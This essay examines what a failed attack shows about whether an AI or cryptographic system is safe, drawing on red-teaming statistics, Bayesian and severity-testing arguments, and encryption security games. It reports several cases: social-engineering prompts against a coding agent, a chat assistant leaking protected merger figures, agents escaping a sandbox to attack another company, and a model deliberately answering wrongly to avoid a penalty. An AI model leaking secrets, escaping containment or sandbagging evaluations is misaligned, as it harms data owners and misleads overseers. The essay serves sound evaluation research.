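# When an attacker's failure counts as evidence that a property holds

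## What does it mean to say that an attack failed?

People often support a claim that a system is safe by reporting that someone tried to break it and failed. Cryptographers trust ciphers that have withstood decades of attempts to break them, and AI companies publish tests in which hired attackers could not get a model to misbehave. Researchers use the same reasoning when they study data privacy and when they test whether an AI model has a dangerous ability. These four fields have different rules about who has to try, how hard they have to try, and what conclusion their failure supports.

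*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example involving Letta Code, an open-source coding agent, which is an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own. The agent worked in a private code repository, where collaborators opened an issue and it did the work and replied in the same thread. It could read login credentials and had instructions not to disclose them. The attacker was Promptfoo, an automated service for testing AI systems, which posted through a collaborator's account and was limited to ten messages. It first posed as a tester who needed the plain text of a key to compare with a stored copy. The agent refused and offered the key's length and part of a hash instead. In the fourth message, Promptfoo got the agent to try the key in a login, which the server rejected. In the fifth, it used that rejection as a reason to ask for the full request header,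 but the agent refused because the header contained the key. Requests for byte values and for probes with fragments of the key also failed. The researchers then searched all ten replies for the secret values and found none.

The attack failed, and someone checked that it failed, but it is less clear what this is evidence of. Perhaps the agent guards secrets well, or perhaps an eleventh message would have worked. In a second case from the same paper, Promptfoo posed as an ordinary member of a company group chat and tried to get the figures in a management-only memo about a merger, with a budget of five messages. The chat's AI assistant turned down the early requests. In the fourth message the attacker quoted what it claimed was a project lead's approval, and the assistant accepted the quotation without verifying it. In the fifth the attacker named the other agent that held the memo, and the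 assistant fetched all three protected values and posted them to the group. With a budget of four messages, there would have been no disclosure, and the case would have counted as another failed attack.

### One example against all attacks

A single working example proves that some attack on a system succeeds, and anyone can check the example by running it. No finite list of failed attacks can prove that every attack fails, because that claim covers all possible attacks, including those nobody has thought of. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) is the classic statement of this point for computer security. It argues that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure.

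*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) makes this precise. A violation is a fixed event, such as an escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code). A tester can check whether a violation occurs within s steps by running a program P on an input x for that many steps. P is unsafe if the check finds a violation for some x and some s, and safe if it finds none for every x and every s. Logicians call statements of the "some" form Σ1 and statements of the "every" form Π1. One exploit, meaning an input that produces the violation, proves that P is unsafe, but showing that P is safe requires a proof that covers all inputs at once.

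Kang and Kim prove that even a very clever attacker's failure does not guarantee that a program is safe. Suppose an attacker proposes inputs one after another, and a stopping rule sets how many may fail before the search ends with the report "no violation found". The rule may depend on the program. If a computer could carry out both the attack and the rule, then however clever the attacker is, there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which the search ends with that report.

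Suppose the search missed only finitely many unsafe programs. We could list those in a table, check the table before running the search, and so correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. But this method would also solve the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether an arbitrary computation ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do that. It would solve the halting problem because, for any computation, we can build a program that first runs it and then does something known to be a violation. That program is unsafe exactly when the computation finishes. This assumes that at least one program can commit a violation, and that running a harmless computation first neither causes nor prevents it. The search must therefore miss infinitely many unsafe programs. Training the attacker on every exploit ever written changes which inputs it tries first, but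 it would still miss infinitely many.

A practical example is a breach in July 2026. Agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment through its package registry, which fetches software and was the only part connected to the internet. Roughly 700 agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that it had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

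The theorem concerns a single procedure applied to all programs, so a particular program can still have a proof of safety. The usual method is to find a condition that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Such a condition covers every run without anyone checking the runs one by one. "Infinitely many" programs also need not be most programs, and the theorem leaves open how often a given search errs on the programs that people actually write. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to real computers, since a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states and someone could in principle check them all. Kang and Kim concede this and answer that 2^n is far beyond what any defender can compute. That seems right, but their answer concerns how much computation the check requires, which is a matter of degree.

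Their notion of assurance, however, is too coarse for most decisions. A claim has assurance if a formal proof of it is available and otherwise has none, so a sandbox that has survived a million expert attacks lacks assurance of safety just as much as one that nobody has ever attacked. Herley notes that many practitioners have already stopped treating security as all-or-nothing and now treat it as a matter of degree. A failed attack can make safety more probable without establishing it, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate by how much.

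### The terms of a test

Weighing a failure requires knowing who failed and at what. The *property* is what someone claims is true of the system. For Letta Code, the claim is that credentials stay hidden from the repository's collaborators. The *attacker* is any person, program or procedure that tries to show that the property does not hold. The *win condition* is the observable event that counts as success. Zhou and colleagues required an actual credential value to appear in a reply that the attacker could read. An agent that only said it had leaked something would not have counted.

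The *threat model* states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. Here the attacker is a collaborator who can post in one issue thread and has no other access. The *budget* is how many attempts or how much computing, time, money or expertise the attacker may use; here it was ten messages. An *adaptive* attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it and to earlier results. Promptfoo was only partly adaptive. It used each reply to write the next message, but Zhou and colleagues describe giving it the objective and the permitted operations, and do not mention giving it access to the agent's security instructions.

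A claim that an attack failed should specify whether a single attempt failed or the attacker never reached the goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the *attack success rate*, the main figure usually reported in AI red-teaming, is usually the share of goals that an attacker reached rather than the share of attempts that worked. These shares can differ greatly. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 392 independent attempts reaches the goal about 98% of the time.

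The threat model needs particular care because even a proof covers only what its model includes. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes the case of seL4, a small operating-system core of 8,700 lines of code. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that information flows only where the security policy allows. Four years later, the confidentiality guarantee was violated by Spectre, an attack outside the proof's model that infers secrets from small differences in execution time.

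The designers of DFC, a candidate in the contest to choose the US Advanced Encryption Standard, offered a proof that it was secure against some forms of attack. According to the contest's *Status Report on the First Round*, other cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher with methods that the proof did not cover. The designers agreed that provable security is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

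Leaving the attacker out altogether is worse. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits 12 studies of schemes for generating secret keys from biological data and finds none of their 24 security claims fully supported, often because the study had defined no attacker. Several studies cited passing randomness tests as evidence of strength, but an attacker can sometimes reproduce a key that looks random.

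### Failures that are not null results

A *null result* is a test in which the attacker properly carried out the attack and did not succeed. Many apparent null results don't meet this definition. For example, Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This isn't a null result, because nobody knows whether anyone tried to guess the password.

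In automated testing, an attack may never reach the agent being tested. Zhou and colleagues record execution failures separately from completed runs, because an undelivered message or a timeout does not show that the agent resisted the attack. Such failures can be common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses the Terminal-Bench tests of AI agents, reports filtering out roughly 27% of trials because of infrastructure errors such as crashed sandboxes and failed logins. Counting those trials as model failures would have greatly understated what the models could do.

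Timeouts are harder to classify. If the testing software stalls before the agent starts work, no test took place. If the agent starts but runs out of time after, say, an hour, the result is fair evidence that it cannot do the task within an hour, but poor evidence that it cannot do the task at all. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state a timed-out agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of those graded runs pass.

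Then there is faulty scoring. In red-teaming, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is often itself a language model, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured success rate as

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of real failures the judge miscounts as successes) × (1 − true rate).

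In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs. The measured success rate is 46% on the first system, where the judge misses more successes than it raises false alarms, and 60% on the second, where it does the reverse. If the judge catches no real successes and raises no false alarms, the measured rate is zero for any system.

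*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects comparable faults from capability tests. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks, and a scoring bug in the HCAST task suite led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper recommends reading the record of what the agent did as well as the final score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that when a model scores zero across many trials, testers suspect a broken task or grader before an incapable model. This should concern safety testers, because a claim of safety would cite the same zeros as evidence.

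The Letta Code run passes these checks because the messages arrived, the agent answered all ten, and the researchers looked for the secret itself. It is therefore a genuine null result, but Zhou and colleagues conclude from such a result only that the specified attack was not demonstrated on the service under the tested conditions. They explicitly decline to call the agent secure.

### Four fields

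Cryptographers often define security through a game between a challenger and an attacker. *Zero-knowledge identity authentication for internet of vehicles* describes a version in which the attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a computation's output. The table compares cryptography and differential privacy with red-teaming and capability testing.

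| Field | Who attacks | What counts as winning | Which attackers the claim covers | What people take failure to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | In the definition, any algorithm within a computing limit; in practice, code-breakers | Doing noticeably better than blind guessing in a defined game | All attackers within that limit who keep to the rules of the game | That the problem underlying the scheme is probably hard |
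| Differential privacy | In the definition, anyone who sees the output; in practice, an auditor | Telling whether one person's data was present more reliably than the stated limit allows | All attackers, whatever their computing power or outside knowledge | That this audit found no leak beyond the limit; the guarantee itself comes from a proof |
| Red-teaming of AI systems | Hired experts, volunteers or automated tools | Getting a forbidden output or action, as a judge scores it | Attackers with the access and budget in the threat model, where the testers state one | That the safeguards hold against attackers of about this strength |
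| Dangerous-capability testing | The evaluator | Getting the model to complete the dangerous task | Ideally, anyone who might later draw the capability out; in practice, those no more skilled or better funded than the evaluator | That the model lacks the capability, or lacks it at this level of effort |

In cryptography and differential privacy, the claim that a property holds covers a whole class of attackers, and a proof extends it to attackers nobody has tested. Cryptographic proofs rely on assumptions, such as that a certain calculation is infeasible, and Herley observes that a successful attack would show such an assumption to be wrong. Red-teaming and capability testing usually offer no proof, so the claim about all other attackers rests on the ones who actually tried, and their strength matters far more.

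Capability testing follows the same logic as other attacks, even though the evaluator means no harm and the party that fails seems to be the model. The property is that the model cannot do some dangerous thing. The evaluator attacks that property by *elicitation*, which means trying to get the model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. One successful run refutes the property, but after an unsuccessful run the model might still succeed with a prompt or tool that the evaluator did not try. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes it as widely accepted in the field that tests establish only a lower bound on capability, and cites Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 finding that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds.

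Treating the evaluator as an attacker also clarifies how to interpret a refusal. If a red-teamer is testing whether a model declines dangerous requests, a refusal is a valid null result because the property held. But if an evaluator is testing whether the model could carry out the request, a refusal means that the attempt never took place. Kirgis and colleagues report that benchmarks nevertheless score refusals as failures, whether the model declines openly or stops working without explanation. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because performing too well would bring a penalty. A deliberately wrong answer gets the same score as one caused by inability.

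## How much should a failed attack change what we believe?

A failed attack is evidence that a property holds only if the attack was more likely to fail on a system with the property than on one without it. The further apart those two probabilities are, the stronger the evidence.

Let q1 be the chance that one trial of an attack reports a success if the system is flawed, and q0 the chance that it reports a success if the property holds. We might expect q0 to be zero, but judges sometimes raise false alarms. Also, if the property is only that harm is rare, a system that has the property will still do harm occasionally. One trial fails with probability 1 − q1 on a flawed system and 1 − q0 on a sound one. If the trials are independent we can multiply, so n failures in a row have probability (1 − q1)^n on a flawed system and (1 − q0)^n on a sound one. Dividing the first by the second gives the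 *likelihood ratio*:

L = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

If L is 1, the failures are no evidence either way. The closer L is to 0, the more they favour the property.

To update a belief with L, we write the belief as odds, meaning the probability of a flaw divided by the probability that the property holds. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times L. If an attack has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, and we think the system is as likely to be flawed as not, the odds of a flaw start at 1. After one failure they are 1 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which is a probability of 10%. A second independent failure brings them to 1/81, or about 1.2%. For someone who began 90% sure of a flaw, the odds would start at 9, and one failure would lower them only to 1, a probability of 50%.

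Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. A failed trial at these rates is worth log2(9), or about 3.17 bits. If q1 and q0 are equal, L is 1 and the failure is worth nothing, even when both are 0.9. Such an attack reports success on nine systems in ten whether or not they are flawed, so an occasional failure doesn't help to tell them apart. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five independent failures together give 2.92 bits, less than a single failure of the first attack. The attack success rate on flawed systems is the same in all three cases, so it can't be what determines the value of a failure. (Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and they don't describe any actual red team.)

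Whenever q1 is larger than q0, L is below 1, so a failed attack is at least some evidence that the flaw is absent. This contradicts the literal meaning of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but the evidence can be so slight that the slogan is good practical advice.

### What a clean benchmark shows

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. Suppose a model answers all of them without producing anything harmful. If its harm rate on such prompts is p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^520. To find the harm rate that would leave a 5% chance of no harmful answers to n prompts, we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

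This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For 520 prompts, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 0.57%, we would see no cases in 520 prompts less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. Calculating that probability would require a prior belief about the rate.

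The same clean sheet can be nearly useless as evidence for the claim a developer wants to make. According to Kaur, the most common claim in safety reports is that harm was cut by half. Suppose a model's harm rate is either still 0.1% or has fallen to 0.05%. A clean sheet has a 59.4% chance at the higher rate and a 77.1% chance at the lower one, so L = 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Both rates are well below the 0.57% bound, so it can't help to choose between them.

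For more common harms, the result is much stronger. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no harmful answers in 520 gives L = 0.073, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. Kaur argues from such cases that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless have overcorrected, and the arithmetic supports this. Kaur also points out that, at these rates, finding no harmful answers is 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as finding one. A single harmful answer would still favour the lower rate because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five in 520.

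Testing of this kind is of limited use for rare harms. Suppose we want to know whether a harm occurs at a given rate or at half that rate, and we can run 100,000 independent prompts, which Kaur takes as the practical ceiling. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, then even if no prompt produces the harm, the odds of the higher rate won't fall by half. Some of the harms that people worry about most may be this rare, so a larger benchmark would often be the wrong thing to ask for.

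All these figures apply only to prompts like those in the test. A model could be harmless on every kind of prompt in the benchmark and still respond harmfully to most of the prompts it receives in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

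### What counts as one trial

The exponent n in the formula counts independent trials, and it is easy to overcount them. Benchmark prompts often come from templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. If each family has ten paraphrases that always get the same answer, ρ is 1, the design effect is 10, and 520 prompts count as 52. Milder correlation still matters. With families of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts count as about 153. As a rough guide, the rule of three then gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur notes that adjusting n this way is only an approximation and that modeling the correlation directly is better, but either way,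 similar prompts make a result with no successful attacks less informative.

Repeated sampling raises the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among those 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. That rate matters more for deployment because users receive responses.

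An adaptive attacker reduces the correct number of trials further. When an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each on the reply to the last, the messages are neither independent nor alike, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The ten messages that Promptfoo sent to Letta Code therefore count as one failure. If q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 for that campaign, its failure would give L = 1/9. Treating the ten messages as ten trials at those rates would give an L of about one in 3.5 billion. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign.

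This counting rule doesn't put adaptive attackers at a disadvantage, because a good campaign can have a far higher q1 than any single prompt. One failed campaign at those rates provides 3.17 bits of evidence. A tester choosing between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to get the same amount.

### How much evidence is enough

How small L must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let R be the cost of deploying a flawed system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a sound one. Deployment has the lower expected cost if the probability of a flaw, multiplied by R, is no greater than the probability that the property holds. In other words, the odds of a flaw must be no higher than 1/R. Those odds are the prior odds times L, so the requirement is

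L ≤ 1 / (R × prior odds).

A regulator who considers a flawed deployment 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs L to be 0.01 or less. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, two failures of the attack give 0.012, which is slightly too high, and three are enough. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need 915 clean prompts to meet the same standard when the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. It would need 9,204 for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 for rates of 0.01% and 0.005%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

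The prior odds matter as much as how bad an error would be. If the regulator began with odds of one to nine, L would only have to reach 0.09. So two people with different prior odds can agree on how strong the evidence from a failed attack is and how bad an error would be, and still disagree about whether to deploy.

### Flaws the attacker could never find

Restarting a campaign from scratch removes the most obvious dependence between trials, but not all of it. Some flaws may be beyond any method the attacker knows, in which case every new campaign will miss them for the same reason. The formula for L doesn't account for this because it uses one value of q1 for all flawed systems.

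Kaur does not work through this case, and the arithmetic here is a new application of the same rule. Suppose that half of all systems of some type are flawed, and that a fifth of the flaws are beyond the attacker's methods. On the other four fifths, each campaign succeeds with probability q. Let u be the share of flaws out of reach, here 0.2. On a system with one of those flaws, the attacker reports a success only by mistake, just as on a sound system, so failures there are no evidence at all. Averaging over the two kinds of flaw gives

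L = u + (1 − u) × [(1 − q) / (1 − q0)]^n.

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and L approaches u. The odds of a flaw started at 1, so they approach 0.2. The probability of a flaw therefore never falls below 0.2/1.2, or one in six, however many times the attacker fails.

The table uses q = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1. It compares this calculation with the simple formula, which uses the average success rate over all flawed systems, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

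| Failed campaigns | Probability of a flaw, simple formula with q1 = 0.74 | Probability of a flaw when a fifth of flaws are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| Endless | 0% | 16.7% |

The two calculations give the same result after the first failure, then diverge quickly. By the third failure, the simple formula makes a flaw seem about seven times less likely than it is. Measuring the attacker's average success rate accurately wouldn't reveal the problem, because 0.74 is the correct average.

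After two or three failures, a tester learns little by sending the same attacker back, but can learn much more from a second attacker with different methods. If the second attacker could reliably find half of the flaws the first could not, and also failed, the lower limit on the probability of a flaw would drop from one in six to one in eleven. To get that probability below 1% from even odds, the attackers together would have to be able to find about 99% of flaws. If a missed flaw is at least five times as bad as a needless delay, no number of failures by the first attacker can justify deployment in the original example.

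The weak point of this calculation is u, because nobody can count the flaws that no known method finds. The value of one fifth is only an example. But leaving u out means assuming it is zero, which is usually a worse guess.

### Severe tests

Some philosophers of science prefer not to use probabilities of this kind. Karl Popper held that we should judge a hypothesis by how well it survives serious attempts to refute it, and he called a hypothesis that survives them *corroborated*. Corroboration describes how well tested a claim is, not how likely it is to be true. He thought a universal law about an infinite domain had probability zero, however many tests it had passed.

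According to *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), "sincerely trying" to find flaws is not enough to make a test serious. Mayo (2006) complains that Popper's followers recommend well-corroborated hypotheses without showing that any of their testing methods are severe. The same complaint applies to a red team that reports how many hours its experts spent but gives no reason to think they would have found a flaw if there were one.

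Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has turned Popper's idea into a measurable requirement. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, holds that when a test detects no error, this is a good indication that the error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it had it existed. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, splits the requirement into two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must be a high probability, called the *severity* of the test, that the hypothesis would not have passed so well if it were false.

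The rule of three fits this account. If a model's harm rate were 0.57%, 520 prompts would produce at least one harmful answer 95% of the time. Getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts therefore tests the claim that the rate is below 0.57% with a severity of 95%. The severity is only about 41% for the claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

The severity account and the Bayesian account agree on much about failed attacks. Both make the value of a failure depend on how likely the attack was to succeed against a flawed system. Both also dismiss an attack that succeeds 90% of the time whether or not the system is flawed (q1 = q0 = 0.9). Mayo's severity account can seem to accept this attack, because a flawed system would have failed the test 90% of the time, but the attack does not meet the account's first condition, that the data agree with the hypothesis. Mayo and the statistician Aris Spanos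 count data as agreeing with a hypothesis only if the data are more probable when it is true than when it is false, and here they are equally probable.

When a claim could be false in several ways, Mayo calculates severity for the way that the test is least able to detect. For the claim "this system has no flaw", that is a flaw the attacker can't find, so the severity stays low however many attacks fail. The narrower claim that the system has no flaw of the kinds this attacker can find may pass a severe test. Mayo's approach has the advantage of not requiring a guess at u. But it doesn't give a probability that the system is flawed, and someone weighing the risks of deployment against the risks of delay needs that probability, or at least a bound on it.

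One of Mayo's two objections to relying on likelihood ratios is that a ratio compares only the hypotheses that someone chose to compare. The absence of harmful responses to the 520 prompts favours a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 1% by about 143 to 1, but barely distinguishes 0.05% from 0.1%. van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, reply that testing is always comparative, and that a test can't be called stringent until someone specifies the alternative. I think both points are right for failed attacks, and that a likelihood ratio is informative only if it comes with the two rates it compares and those are the rates that matter for the decision.

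The other objection is that a likelihood ratio can ignore how the tester arrived at the data. A company could run 20 independent benchmarks of 520 prompts each and publish only one that produced no harmful responses. A model with a harm rate of 0.57% has a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses on any given benchmark, but a 64% chance of doing so on at least one of the 20. Mayo would therefore deny that the published result is a severe test. A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by calculating the likelihood ratio from all 20 runs, or from the probability that the company would have had a run without harmful responses to publish. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the evidential value of the data, once collected, doesn't depend on the severity of the test. They instead consider severity when designing the experiment, by asking how likely it is to yield strong evidence and how likely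 it is to mislead.

### Are the priors and q1 just guesses?

The most common complaint about the Bayesian calculation is that its inputs are made up. This is a serious worry for the prior, because a run of trials without a system failure often can't outweigh a bad prior. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) shows that some priors lead to near certainty after a modest number of successes, while others never do, and acknowledges that an adversary could challenge the choice of prior.

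Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how large the effect can be. They ask how many miles self-driving cars must travel without a fatality before we can claim with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. The Bayesian answer depends on the assessor's prior confidence that the cars had met their design goal of being 100 times safer than humans. It is 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

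Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor to state only what the earlier evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the goal has been met", rather than a complete prior. Their method finds the most pessimistic prior that fits. Here, that prior assumes that cars meeting the goal only just meet it, and that all the others are only just more dangerous than human drivers, which makes the dangerous cars as hard as possible to expose. The method then multiplies the prior odds by L, as before. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 1 to 9 that the cars miss the goal, and 95% confidence requires odds of 1 to 19, so L has to fall only to 9/19. Starting from 10% confidence, L has to fall to 1/171.

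In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend this approach to beliefs about any number of ranges of the failure rate. They warn that the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, and that small departures from independence between trials can change the results significantly.

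Other statisticians think this sort of caution can mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) adds that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Van Dongen and colleagues consider the need for a prior a virtue, because it makes researchers say what they expect before they see the data.

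Mayo answers the complaint by using no prior. In the 2004 chapter, Mayo objects that scientists want to know what the data show apart from anyone's opinions, and uses probability only to describe how often a testing procedure would go wrong. A Bayesian can partly meet this objection by publishing L and letting each reader supply the prior. That seems the best practice for a contested safety claim, since a developer and its critics are unlikely to have the same prior.

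Both sides need q1, however. Severity is the chance that the test would have exposed the flaw, so guessing q1 undermines severity as much as it undermines L. Testers can estimate q1 by running the attack on systems with planted flaws, and they can use cautious bounds where they lack exact values. If they can show only that q1 is at least 0.5 and q0 is at most 0.1, one failed attack gives an L of at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which is less than one bit of evidence.

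Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, suggests a use for failures even when q1 is low. Geologists who study the distant past often argue from what they have not found, although they seldom had a high chance of finding it. Brewer defends this on practical grounds, because treating the absence as evidence gives researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions, such as whether traces would have survived. A failed attack can likewise lead testers to ask whether the tools suited the target or the attacker had enough time. But until someone answers those questions, a failure with a low q1 should barely change the odds.

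## How does cryptography define security by an attacker's failure?

To judge what a failed attack shows, a tester has to estimate how likely the attacker was to find a flaw. Cryptographers try to avoid this estimate by proving a claim about every attacker within stated resource limits. They first have to define exactly what these attackers fail to do.

Choosing which failure by an attacker should define security is harder than it looks. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) describes some flawed definitions of secure encryption. One requires only that no attacker can feasibly work out the secret key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged would meet it. Another requires that no attacker can feasibly recover the whole message, but a scheme that encrypts only the second half and leaves the first half readable would meet that.

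*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) set the stricter goal that an attacker who sees the ciphertext (the encrypted message) should learn nothing about the message. People playing cards by telephone need this, because leaking even the colour of a card would spoil the game. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) made the goal precise as *semantic security*, which means that seeing the ciphertext doesn't let an attacker efficiently compute anything about the message that they couldn't have efficiently computed without it.

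Suppose a client sends encrypted orders to a broker, and 70% of them are orders to buy. An attacker who always guesses "buy" is right 70% of the time without seeing the ciphertext, so that success rate doesn't show that the cipher is weak. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient attacker can guess this, or anything else about the message, noticeably better with the ciphertext than without it.

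Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme has this property if no efficient attacker can find two messages and tell their encryptions apart. Cryptographers usually work with this simpler condition, stated as a game.

### The game, move by move

In *Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway set out the game for encryption between two parties who share a secret key. Its full name is left-or-right indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker can be any program, and it has every detail of the encryption scheme except the key.

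1. The challenger picks a key at random and tosses a fair coin to choose "left" or "right". It keeps both secret.
2. The attacker sends two messages of equal length, a left one and a right one.
3. The challenger encrypts the message on the chosen side and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker studies the reply and may send another pair, up to its limit on queries. The challenger keeps the same key and the same side throughout.
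5. The attacker answers "left" or "right", and wins if it is correct.

The two messages in each pair must be the same length because ordinary encryption doesn't hide length. The attack is called chosen-plaintext because the attacker decides what the challenger encrypts. The attacker can get an ordinary encryption of any message by submitting it as both messages in a pair. The attack is also adaptive, since each pair can depend on earlier replies.

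An attacker who tosses a coin wins half the time, so the *advantage* measures how much better than this it does:

advantage = (chance of answering "right" when the side is right) − (chance of answering "right" when the side is left).

If these chances are 80% and 30%, the advantage is 0.5. The attacker then wins 80% of the games where the side is right and 70% of those where it is left, or 75% overall. In general, the advantage is twice the chance of winning, minus one. An attacker who always answers "right" has an advantage of zero.

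### Playing against a deterministic cipher

A *deterministic* cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key. An attacker can beat any such cipher with two queries. It picks two different messages of equal length, X and Y, and puts X on the left and Y on the right in the first query. In the second, it puts Y on both sides.

If the challenger is encrypting the right-hand messages, both replies are encryptions of Y, so they match. If it is encrypting the left-hand messages, the replies are encryptions of X and Y, which must differ so that the receiver can tell which message to recover. The attacker answers "right" if the replies match and "left" if they don't, and it is always correct, so its advantage is 1.

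For the broker's client, this means an eavesdropper can see when two orders are the same. But a tester who attacked the scheme by searching for its 128-bit key would almost certainly fail in any practical amount of time, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. The tester would correctly report a null result, even though another attacker can beat the scheme every time with two queries.

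The fault lies in how the scheme uses the underlying cipher, which may itself be excellent. To meet the definition, a scheme has to use fresh randomness or a changing counter for each encryption, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts.

### Every attacker within a budget

The definition limits attackers' resources but not their methods. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) define a scheme's advantage function as the largest advantage any attacker can achieve with a given running time t, number of queries q and total length of messages. A security claim is then that no attacker running for at most t steps and making at most q queries has an advantage greater than a stated figure.

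Time and queries have separate limits because an attacker can usually compute on their own machine more easily than they can get a victim to encrypt something. The running time also includes the length of the attacker's program, so an enormous table of precomputed answers stored in the program counts toward the time limit.

An attacker's largest possible advantage usually grows with the budget. Cipher block chaining (CBC), a common way of encrypting long messages, combines each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. Bellare and colleagues show that even with an ideal block cipher, the upper limit on an attacker's advantage after n blocks is about n²/2^b, where b is the number of bits in a block. With 64-bit blocks, this limit is about one in 17 million after 8 megabytes of data. It reaches 1 after about 34 gigabytes, at which point it no longer guarantees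 any security. They also found attacks that match the limit up to a constant factor, so the advantage an attacker can actually achieve grows at about the same rate.

### Attackers who can send their own ciphertexts

The attacker in the left-or-right game can have messages encrypted, but can't have anything decrypted. In the *chosen-ciphertext* version, it can also request the decryption of any ciphertext, including ones it makes up, except the challenger's replies, since decrypting one of those would reveal the answer.

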